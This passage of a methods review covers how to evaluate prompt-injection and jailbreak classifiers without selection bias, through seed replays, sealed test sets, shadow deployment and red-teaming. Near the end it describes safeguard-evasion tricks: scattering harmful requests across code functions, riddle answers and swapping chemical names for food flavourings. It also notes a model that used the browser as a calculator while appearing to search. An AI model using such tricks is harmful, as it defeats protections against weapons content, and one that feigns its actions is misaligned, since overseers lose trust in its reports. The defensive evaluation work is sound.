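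Random halves also share any quirks in how the data were built. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited the test data for CASCADE, their own system for detecting prompt injection. Of the 5,000 records, 65.6% are texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone reveals the label. Putting the same texts into wrappers cut the FPR from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0%. A random half of these records, held out for confirmation, would show the same advantage.

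### Replaying the selection

A team can also measure how large a gain its selection procedure produces when no version is better than the old recipe. It retrains the old recipe 20 times, changing only the seed, and treats the runs as 20 new versions. It chooses checkpoints and thresholds the same way as in real development, keeps the best run and records its lead over the old recipe's average. Drawing many groups of 20 from a larger pool of runs shows how much that lead varies.

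Suppose the best of 20 identical baseline runs beats the baseline's mean score by an average of 0.02, and the team reports a gain of 0.025 for its new classifier. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation between runs is 0.02 / 1.87 = 0.011, and the best of 20 identical runs would gain 0.025 or more about 18% of the time. If the report compares the winner with a single baseline run, as most do, random variation in that run raises the figure to about one in three, so the reported gain is weak evidence of improvement. To exceed 95% of the gains seen with identical baselines, it would have to be above 0.030 against the baseline's mean, or about 0.040 against a single run.

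Replaying the search with only the seed changed can underestimate how much selection inflates the best score. Two retrained copies of one recipe may disagree on only 3% of 500 harmful prompts, while two versions with different data or instructions may disagree on 10%. By the earlier formula for versions that share their mistakes, the best of 20 would then score 0.010 too high in the replay and 0.019 too high in the real search.

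Repeating the selection on stored verdicts avoids this problem and needs no training. Tsamardinos and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each item and a column for each version. They draw rows at random with replacement, pick the version that does best on them, and score it on the rows they didn't draw, about 37% of the table. After several hundred repetitions, the average score estimates how well the chosen version does on items that played no part in choosing it. In their experiments, the method removed the bias about as well as nested cross-validation. If jailbreaks are built from templates, a team should draw whole templates rather than individual rows.

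The same table allows a significance test. For each item, the team flips a coin, and on heads it swaps "better than the baseline" and "worse than the baseline" for all versions at once, which preserves the similarities between versions. It then records the largest gain of any version. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the best gain tends to be when no version has a real advantage. Neither method can correct for versions that developers designed after studying the errors on these items.

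The selection can also be rerun on shuffled labels, which removes any real link between the data and the labels. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, ran 124 variants of common classifiers on gene measurements from colon and prostate tissue after randomly reassigning the labels "tumour" and "normal". The best variant still had a median error rate of only 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data. With the true colon labels, the best error rate was 11%. They propose reporting such a result as a fall from 31% to 11%, because the 31% baseline accounts for the number of variants tried.

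Part of that 31% is unrelated to selection. The colon data contain 40 tumours and 22 normal samples, so a classifier that always answers "tumour" is wrong 35% of the time. In the prostate data, which are almost evenly balanced, the best variant was about 8 points better than always choosing the more common class.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues used shuffled outcomes in their attacks on the Ladder because any signal that remains after shuffling comes from chance, while random re-splits of real data mix real associations with overfitting. But a shuffled-label test only checks whether a guard model has learned anything, which is rarely in doubt. A guard with a recall of 0.85 would pass easily, even if its latest half-point gain were all luck. Replaying the baseline is a better test of that gain.

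### Why the replay needs a full log

Leaving failed versions out of the replay can make a weak result look significant. The table continues the example, with a reported gain of 0.025 over the baseline's average.

| Versions in the replay | Average gain of the best | Chance of a gain of 0.025 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.020 | 18% |
| 60 | 0.025 | 45% |

A team that tried 20 versions but counts only the five it took seriously would conclude that the gain is just about significant. If it also chose among three checkpoints per version, the correct row could be closer to 60, depending on how similar the checkpoints are.

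The log should therefore contain every version's verdict on every item, along with its seed, data, instructions and threshold. It should also record why the team created or dropped each version, since only those notes show which versions depended on earlier scores. Averages are not enough because they can hide differences between versions. In the CASCADE audit, two configurations had identical counts of correct and incorrect verdicts, yet one blocked 1,492 requests that the other only referred to a person. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also found from the records that a supposedly shared rule engine in their own system was two different ones. They had already published two earlier versions of the paper with incorrect descriptions.

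Publishing the average score of everything tried is no substitute. Boulesteix and Strobl point out that developers could raise or lower that average almost at will by adding variants of good or bad classifiers.

### Leaving out whole sources

Cross-validation usually puts items from every source into both training and test data. A stricter method is to train on all sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each source. This tests whether a gain carries over to different data, which selection replays can't show.

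Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, evaluated probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 items in total. For probes on the activations of a Llama model, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

One reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can label company emails safe just by recognising the type of text. A separate classifier identified an item's dataset 96.6% of the time. But the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of item, so single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation.

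Some of the fall in AUROC may come from how Fomin calculates it, which is by pooling the scores of many probes, each trained without a different dataset. Tsamardinos and colleagues warn that pooling distorts AUROC when the models' scores are on different scales, and leaving out a whole dataset is more likely to shift the scale than leaving out a random fifth of the data. Pooling does not affect the accuracy losses on individual datasets, which ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points.

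A team can test a claimed improvement by running the old and new recipes on every left-out source and counting how often the new one wins. Winning on 12 of 16 sources gives a p-value of 0.08 in a sign test, and winning on 13 gives 0.02. Sources that share an attack method should be left out together, because otherwise the test provides little evidence about new methods.

Selection can also bias scores on left-out datasets. Fomin found that one layer of the Llama model gave 82.3% accuracy on left-out datasets and the final layer gave 81.8%, but reported results for the final layer as the natural default. If a team used these scores to choose the layer, data mix and training settings, the left-out datasets would become development sets.

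### Gate AI's test harness

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes how a vendor tests its own detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. The vendor uses five-fold cross-validation on 12,111 items from 16 public benchmarks. It applies one threshold to every benchmark, chosen to give the highest F1 with a false positive rate of at most 1%. At that threshold, the detector has an F1 of 97.4% and a recall of 95.4%.

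Using one threshold for every benchmark removes one source of inflated scores. When Goehausen and Sousa retuned the threshold on individual benchmarks to match a competitor's FPR, F1 rose from 80.2% to 91.9% on one and from 74.6% to 83.6% on another. An operator who doesn't know which benchmark a request resembles can't make that adjustment.

The harness also leaves out each source in turn, looks for near-duplicates across folds and checks whether the detector mainly reacts to long inputs. These checks are worth copying, but several have limits:

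- **Shuffled labels.** The routine check shuffles the labels after the detector has made its predictions. Even a detector that had memorised every answer would then score at chance, so the check can't reveal overfitting. Retraining on shuffled labels would be informative, and the harness supports it, but the routine check omits it.
- **Threshold.** The search for the 1% threshold uses the same predictions that produce the headline score. The effect is probably small, since it is one choice on roughly 3,300 safe items. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 was less stable, ranging from 0.20 to 0.65 across the five folds.
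- **Folds and seeds.** The headline score comes from folds that can separate near-duplicates, and the whole pipeline uses one seed. The confidence intervals cover items but not retraining.
- **Comparisons.** For every competitor except Lakera Guard, a commercial detector with its own column, the results table includes a matched-FPR comparison only where retuning improves Gate AI's score. Goehausen and Sousa state this rule openly, but it still selects favourable results.

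The vendor runs the same suite at every release, so each release's scores can influence the next version. The deployed model also has extra training on internal data, so the published scores don't describe it exactly.

### Training on earlier attacks and testing on later ones

If the items have dates, a team can train on the older ones and test on the newer ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month and tested it on the following nine. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

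They then retrained the detector every week, using either correct labels or the detector's own predictions on the past week's prompts. The table gives recall over ten seeds.

| Training | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% ± 2.00 | 95.8% ± 2.00 |
| Weekly, correct labels | 99.8% ± 0.03 | 99.7% ± 0.03 |
| Weekly, own verdicts | 99.8% ± 0.04 | 99.7% ± 0.06 |

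At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, retraining clearly helps, but at 1% the intervals overlap. Piet and colleagues ran each of their other experiments only once. In one, which used a week of initial labels instead of a month, the detector retrained on its own verdicts had 97.5% recall at a 1% FPR, compared with 98.0% for the detector that was never retrained. Given the spread in the main experiment, a half-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that retraining lowered recall.

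The dataset is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were made by drawing daily from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and combining each draw with a different harmful request. A template that was popular in March can appear again in October, so later months are easier than they would be if the attacks were new. Nearly all the jailbreaks also come from different sources than the harmless prompts, so the detector may have learned some of the dataset clues that Fomin describes. The weekly retrained detector caught only 9% and 12% of two types of machine-generated attack absent from the dataset.

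Developers can also tune to the later months when past data are split by time. Piet and colleagues compared retraining schedules, amounts of initial data and several models on the same ten months. Anyone who now picks the best schedule from their results uses knowledge of attacks that a team in March 2023 didn't have. The underlying language model can add to this problem, because Llama 3.2 came out in 2024 and its training text may include jailbreaks from late 2023. A time split is most convincing when the team fixes the recipe before scoring the later period and scores it once. These precautions matter less for traffic that arises after the classifier is frozen, because that traffic couldn't have influenced the classifier.

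### Wording that the evidence permits

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim in a report. In the table, "better" means a difference larger than the relevant uncertainty at the same FPR.

| What the team did | What it can write |
|---|---|
| Chose the best version and scored it on the same data | "It scored higher on the development data." |
| Also replayed the selection from a full log, and the gain exceeded 95% of the replayed gains | "The gain is larger than choosing among this many versions usually produces." |
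| Scored the winner once on a half that had influenced nothing | "This trained model is better on data of this kind." |
| Ran nested cross-validation on data that had not shaped the options | "This choosing procedure gives better classifiers on data of this kind." |
| Retrained both recipes with enough seeds and scored them on an untouched half | "The recipe is better on data of this kind." |
| Left out each source in turn, with one threshold and a recipe fixed beforehand | "The recipe was better on 13 of 16 sources left out of training." |
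| Trained on earlier items and scored later ones once | "The recipe was better on attacks from these later months." |

An accurate report of the 0.025 gain in the worked example would read: "The best of 20 versions scored 0.025 higher than the baseline on the development data, but choosing the best of 20 retrained baselines also produces a gain, which averages 0.02."

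## Sealed test sets and prospective evaluation

A team that can still collect data has better options than correcting an old score. It can keep a labelled set hidden until development ends, or test the chosen version on requests that arrive afterwards. Neither set can influence which version the team chooses, so selection noise doesn't inflate the chosen version's score on it.

### The steps of a sealed test

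The order of the steps matters, because each one removes a choice that the team could otherwise make after seeing results.

1. Sample the items from the traffic or attack sources that the claim is about, keeping their templates and sources out of the development data.
2. Label them under a written policy, using people who cannot see any classifier's verdict.
3. Encrypt the file and publish its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
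4. Freeze the classifier, including its instructions, serving software and threshold. The threshold has to come from other data.
5. State the test in writing: the baseline, the measure, the smallest gain that counts and the analysis code.
6. Score the old and new classifiers once.
7. Retire the set. It can serve as development data from then on, but the next claim needs a new one.

A hash proves that a file has not changed, but not that nobody has read it. If the team keeps the hash on its own computer, it also does not prove when the file was written. A team could also prepare several plans and reveal only the one that worked. A public register with timestamps deals with the last two problems.

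Retiring sets is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of items needed if each of T successive versions gets a fresh set:

T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest tolerable error in any score and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For ten versions, an error of at most 0.02 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 7,500 items per set and 75,000 in total. If all ten versions were fixed in advance, they could share one set of 7,500.

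### Hashed rounds and lockboxes

Two studies from 2026 follow most of these steps, though neither is about safety classifiers. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a fast model that decides whether a water-network alarm comes from a cyberattack, a physical fault, normal operation or a broken sensor. Before each round, the researchers fixed their hypotheses and hashed the analysis code and the question put to the model. Only then did they generate the test data. A script scored each test set once and would not overwrite its output. The researchers then used the scored sets as development data for later rounds.

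They used the second round's data to design a cascade in which the fast model settles an alarm it classifies as harmless if a set of hand-written rules agrees, and a slower language model reviews the rest. Before checking the cascade on the third round's data, they required it to lose no more than 0.03 in average F1 compared with the slow model alone, and to settle at least 15% of alarms without the slow model. They generated the fourth round only after the cascade passed, and included a family of look-alike events that they had not used in any design step. On fresh sealed sets, the cascade settled 35% to 38% of alarms without the slow model and with no loss in F1.

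Mu and colleagues could run so many rounds because a simulator easily produces new data with labels that are correct by construction. A team building a guard model has to find new requests and pay people to label them. The researchers also devised the "unseen" events themselves, whereas real attacks are devised by people outside the team.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes a system that answers questions when a supplied document contradicts what a language model learned in training. Pham Van and Tran ran three external tests, which they call lockboxes, and hashed the system, the rival methods, the data, the scoring program and the hypotheses before each one.

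| Lockbox | Test data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of factual questions | Mixed; the scoring rule later proved too lenient, so they do not count it as evidence |
| 2 | Mintaka and QALD-10, two more sets of factual questions | The registered hypotheses failed |
| 3 | ClashEval (10,942 records) and 1,000 questions on housing law | Mixed |

In the second lockbox, the system scored 21.8 on Mintaka with a Qwen model, while one rival scored 45.9. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Pham Van and Tran traced the loss to a component that often chose an intermediate fact as the final answer. It did this on 493 questions and was right on 14.6% of them. Removing that option raised the score from 23.9 to 46.5 in the mode where the system always answers. But they found the repair by studying the lockbox questions, so 46.5 is a development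 score, and they needed a third lockbox to test the retrained component.

One hypothesis for the third lockbox was that the system would do at least as well as the best rival. The hypothesis failed on ClashEval with a Llama model, where the system scored −29.1 and a method that ignores the document scored −9.5. Pham Van and Tran's abstract reports wins over two other rivals on this test but omits this loss. Readers can notice such an omission when the hypotheses are fixed in advance.

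They also found, after reading the scores, that the registered scoring program kept only the first part of answers written as lists. This barely affected their own system but lowered a plain baseline's score by 30 points, so the system's lead over that baseline was about 41 points under the registered scorer and 11 after the correction. They published both sets of scores and used the smaller lead in the main text. The hash guaranteed only that they had used the registered program, not that it worked. A rehearsal on development items might have caught the bug.

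### Hidden tests run by outsiders

An outside organiser reduces the need to trust the developers. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an occasional exam for language models. The organisers would publish the rules and computing budgets in advance but hide the problems, including the type of task. Developers would commit to one version of their model before seeing the problems, and the organisers would run every entry with the same software. Afterwards they would release the tasks, the scoring code and that software. If they found a scoring error during the event, they would announce it, fix it and rerun every entry. A version for guard models would also need to publish its definitions of harm beforehand, because companies disagree about them.

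MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps less of its test secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight open models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests. The unsafe share rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when the requests were disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The 264 underlying requests come from a public practice set of about 12,000, and only the choice of attacks and the disguised prompts are secret. A developer could therefore train on every underlying request without breaking any rule. Maple and colleagues plan to draw on a private set in future releases.

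Their rules also bar testing any model that helped build the attacks. One such model was tested anyway, because the same Qwen model appeared under two slightly different names. They noticed the overlap after the test, disclosed it and kept the result. Next time they will match models by their underlying weights. Guard developers could easily make a similar mistake, for example by using a guard to filter or label the sealed set it will later be tested on.

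### What a sealed score leaves open

Trying many versions in private doesn't inflate a sealed score, as long as the team chooses between them on other data. But publishing only the best result from several entries or several sealed tests does inflate it, for the same reason as on Chatbot Arena. The organiser therefore needs to limit entries and publish every result.

Outsiders also can't check the labels in a sealed test set. Cruz and Aji describe a case from school mathematics in which two models made the same number of errors on a public test set. After other researchers cleaned the set, one model made eight times as many errors as the other. Those researchers couldn't have cleaned a sealed set. Releasing a sealed set after it is retired lets outsiders check the labels, but too late for decisions that relied on the scores. Letting an auditor inspect a random sample before then is a partial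 remedy.

A sealed test set can still go out of date. If it is sealed in January and opened in December, it contains January's attacks, and by December the developers may have found the same ones on public forums and trained on them. If the sealed items come from the same source as the development data, they also share its quirks. Such a test can show that a gain is not selection noise, but it is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle new kinds of attack. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's reserved set had the opposite problem, because its mix of items differed too much from the development data to measure selection noise.

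### Old and new classifiers on the same traffic

Prospective evaluation solves the problem of outdated test data by using requests that arise after the freeze. The easiest form is silent running, also called shadow deployment. The operator's software sends each live request to both the old and the new classifier but acts only on the old one's output. This gives the operator a paired comparison without users noticing.

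Running the old and new classifiers at the same time matters because traffic changes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked misbehaviour by several ChatGPT models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. An operator who compared last month's flags from the old classifier with this month's from the new one could easily mistake such drift for an improvement in the classifier.

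Running a new classifier silently alongside the old one lets evaluators compare their recall without finding the attacks that both missed. Suppose evaluators label every request that either classifier flagged and find that the old one caught 150 attacks and the new one 160. The new classifier's recall is then 160/150, or about 1.07, times the old one's, however many attacks both missed. But these labels aren't enough to tell whether recall rose from 75% to 80% or from 30% to 32%.

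Silent running also can't show how people respond when the new classifier blocks them. A blocked user may rephrase, complain or leave, and an attacker may try again. A randomised rollout measures these effects by randomly assigning some accounts to the old classifier and others to the new one. The operator should randomise accounts rather than single requests, because otherwise an attacker could resend a blocked request until it reached the weaker classifier. People who label the outcomes should not know which group an account belongs to.

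Randomising makes the comparison unpaired. Distinguishing an FPR of 0.2% from one of 0.1% then takes about 24,000 independent safe requests in each group. Requests from one account resemble each other, so the number needed in practice is higher.

### When one request in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose one live request in 10,000 is harmful. Finding 200 harmful requests by random sampling would mean labelling about 2 million requests. At 30 seconds each, that is about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Even with those 200 requests, an estimated recall of 0.85 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

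The usual shortcut is to sample by score. The team labels most of the requests that a classifier scores as suspicious and very few of the others, then weights each labelled request by the number of requests it represents. In the following example, the 2 million requests contain 200 attacks.

| Score group | Requests | Attacks among them | Requests labelled | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
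| Above the threshold | 2,000 | 160 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Middle | 18,000 | 30 | 1,800 | 10 |
| Low | 1,980,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 990 |

The team labels only 5,800 requests. True recall is 160/200, or 80%. In a typical sample, people find three attacks in the middle group and none in the low group, so the estimate is 160/190, or 84%. But the sample has a 1% chance of including one of the ten attacks in the low group. That request counts as 990 attacks, and estimated recall drops to 160/1,180, or 14%.

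The method is unbiased, meaning the estimated number of attacks is right on average over many repetitions, but any one estimate can be far off. Finding no attacks in a sample of 2,000 low-scoring requests is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 2,970 attacks among all low-scoring requests. Based on this sample alone, recall could be as low as 5%.

Labeling more requests in the low-scoring group improves the recall estimate slowly. An independent second signal, such as user reports or the output of a slower, stronger model, helps more if it picks out attacks that the classifier missed. When comparing two classifiers, the team should group requests by the higher of the two scores. Otherwise an attack that the old classifier caught and the new one scored low could carry a weight of 990. If none of this is possible, the team can report recall only for requests above a stated score.

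Williams and colleagues suggest the same kind of weighted sampling for rare failures of language models. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1 million.

### OpenAI's forecasts

The study by Williams and colleagues tests language models rather than classifiers, but it is one of the most detailed published attempts by an AI company to predict a safety result before release. They took the openings of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, generated the next reply with the unreleased model, and used another model to grade those replies. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour was their forecast for real use, which they compared with the rates measured by the same grader after release. A team building a safety classifier could do this more easily for user requests, because it would only need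 to rescore existing text, but for replies it would need to generate new ones whenever the model being screened changes.

The researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They predicted the simulation would beat two simpler methods. One assumed that every rate would match the previous model's, and the other extrapolated from tests on deliberately difficult prompts.

| Forecasts | Timing | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against difficult prompts |
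|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 March, before the measured traffic | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised | 20 April, after that traffic but before the team saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | After the team saw the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the forecasts of 6 March were prospective, and they supported neither prediction. Williams and colleagues describe them as made before release, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. The discrepancy does not affect the test, because the measured traffic began seven days after release. The April forecasts came from an improved simulation and amount to a sealed test, since the data already existed but the team had not looked at it. The last row gives results after correcting errors in the data for both comparison methods, and the researchers say its 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

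The forecasts may still be useful. Over three releases, two of them analysed in hindsight, they were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

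### Anthropic's live traffic and red teams

Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on production traffic and also paid red-teamers to try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Production traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
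|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, which judges requests and replies separately | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier that reads the request and reply together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system, with a probe as its first stage | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The researchers contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for an earlier system. But their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The new design therefore seems to explain little of the drop from 0.38%. Its clearest advantage is that it adds only about an eighth as much computation as the less compute-intensive of those two intermediate systems.

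The final system also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. Its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the previous generation's 0.019. The real uncertainty is greater because repeated attempts by one person are not independent. The guarded model, the questions and the payments also changed between some rounds. The four rounds found 21 vulnerabilities in total, but showing that a new classifier halves the rate would take about 65, counted across two systems that receive equal numbers of independent attempts.

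Two parts of this work were prospective: the final system's silent run on live traffic and the red-teaming. The silent run measured flags but not misses. The red-teaming was prospective because people wrote their attacks while interacting with the system, so developers could not have tuned it to those exact prompts.

The live results also show that public conversations are only a rough stand-in for real traffic. The first two systems' thresholds were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat, their average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

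### Attackers who adapt

Comparing classifiers on live traffic tends to favour the new one. While the old classifier is doing the blocking, attackers abandon whatever it catches and keep using whatever it misses, so the attacks it misses are overrepresented in the traffic. A new classifier that is no better overall, but has different blind spots, will catch some of these attacks and look like an improvement. After the switch, attackers will start looking for its blind spots too. Running the new classifier silently, without letting it block anything, can't reveal this because attackers have nothing to respond to.

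Cunningham and colleagues describe how attackers adapted to the previous generation of classifiers. Some scattered a harmful request across the functions of a program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with food flavourings, so that the reply looked harmless on its own. A test set collected before anyone had thought of these tricks would not have revealed the weakness.

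The result of a red-team test depends heavily on the attackers' effort. No participant in Anthropic's paid programme found a universal jailbreak (one attack that worked on all the questions) for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the test to the strongest credible attacker within a stated budget. Its example is the UK's AI Security Institute, whose experts found a way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and then used a coding agent to build software that applied it automatically to one request after another.

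A fair comparison of two classifiers should give red-teamers the same time, tools and pay for each, and randomly assign each red-teamer to one of the two. Repeating the exercise after release, on the same budget, would show how quickly the better classifier's advantage fades.

### What medical trials do differently

Medicine has a better way of finding missed cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include many that the screening missed.

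HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a trial of 105,934 women, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, or about 82 cancers against 93. The trial could show that AI support was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, but the difference is too small to show that it was better on this measure. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and that specificity (one minus the FPR) was 98.5% in both groups.

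This kind of follow-up is rarely available for safety classifiers, because people who obtain dangerous instructions don't report back. User complaints and later abuse investigations provide some of the missing labels, but probably a small and unrepresentative share.

The trial also shows the value of deciding in advance when to analyse the results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which was specified in the protocol. AI support had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading 5.1, with a p-value of 0.052. The researchers reported only that detection had not fallen. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would have made a false finding of improvement much more likely.

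A non-inferiority margin needs to suit the error rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used a margin of 5%. The AI flagged 6.5% of women for further tests and the first human reader flagged 5.5%, yet the AI's specificity counted as non-inferior. A margin of 5 points would be too wide to be useful for a chatbot meant to block only 0.1% of safe requests.

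Repeated updates create another problem, which medical statisticians call bio-creep. If each update is allowed to be half a point worse than the version before it, ten approved updates can lose five points in total. Comparing each update with the original version as well as its predecessor prevents this.

Labelled medical data are scarce, so retiring a test set after one use may be impractical. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) proposes ways to approve a series of changes on the same set. They use multiple-testing procedures that reallocate a passing change's share of the permitted error rate to later tests. One version also accounts for the correlation between results, which helps on small samples. A guard team could use such a scheme between major releases, although the test set would still become outdated.

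### A complete design for one claimed gain

Suppose a team believes that a new training recipe raises a guard's recall on jailbreak requests from 85% to 88%, with both recipes at an FPR of 0.1%. A full test could look like this:

| Part | Choice fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Seeds | 20 per recipe, with every run counted |
| Sealed set | 3,000 harmful requests from 1,500 sources, two from each |
| Thresholds | Set for each model on 100,000 separate safe requests |
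| Primary measure | Average difference in recall between the recipes |
| Smallest gain that counts | The whole 95% interval must lie above 1 point |
| Silent run | 2 million live requests, with people labelling everything that either classifier flags |
| Margin for false alarms | FPR no more than 0.01 points above the old classifier's |
| Red team | Equal budgets against both classifiers, assigned at random |
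| Randomised rollout | 40,000 accounts per group for four weeks |

The number of seeds leaves room for error in the estimated spread between runs, since ten pilot runs could suggest a standard deviation of 1 point when the true value is 1.8. With a correlation of 0.3 between requests from the same source, the 3,000 requests provide about as much information as 2,300 independent ones. If the two models in a pair disagree on 10% of requests, and the variance is split between items and interaction as in the earlier example, the standard error of the gain is about 0.7 points. A true gain of 3 points is then 2.8 standard errors above the 1-point minimum, which gives the test 80% power. Training all 40 models would take 220 GPU-hours at HiveTraceGuard-Pro's five and a half hours per run.

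Before opening the sealed set, the team also has to name the model it will deploy, such as the one trained with the first seed. It tests that model against the current one only if the recipe passes, so the second test needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

The silent run mainly checks false alarms. If the two classifiers share half of their false alarms, people will need to label about 3,200 flagged requests. Confirming the margin takes about 785,000 independent safe requests, and the run's 2 million allow for users who send many similar ones. The run can't confirm the gain in recall, because the new classifier should catch only about six more of the roughly 200 attacks than the old one, with a standard error of 4.5. Confirming even that the gain is above zero would take nearly 9 million requests.

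To measure how many users the new classifier wrongly blocks, the team counts accounts with a successful complaint. Forty thousand accounts per group are enough to detect a rise in the share of such accounts from 2.0% to 2.3%. Testing five times at the 5% level and stopping at the first significant result would raise the chance of a false finding to about 14%. The team therefore checks the results only once before the end, halfway through, and stops early only if the p-value is below 0.001 or the new classifier breaks a safety limit set in the plan. Otherwise, the rollout ends on the planned date.

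The team can use each sealed set for only one test. If the recipe fails, the team publishes the failure, moves the set into its development data and collects a new sealed set before trying again. The report on any later success should give the number of attempts, because a recipe that only just reaches the 1-point minimum has about a 7% chance of passing at least one of three tests, compared with 2.5% for a single test.
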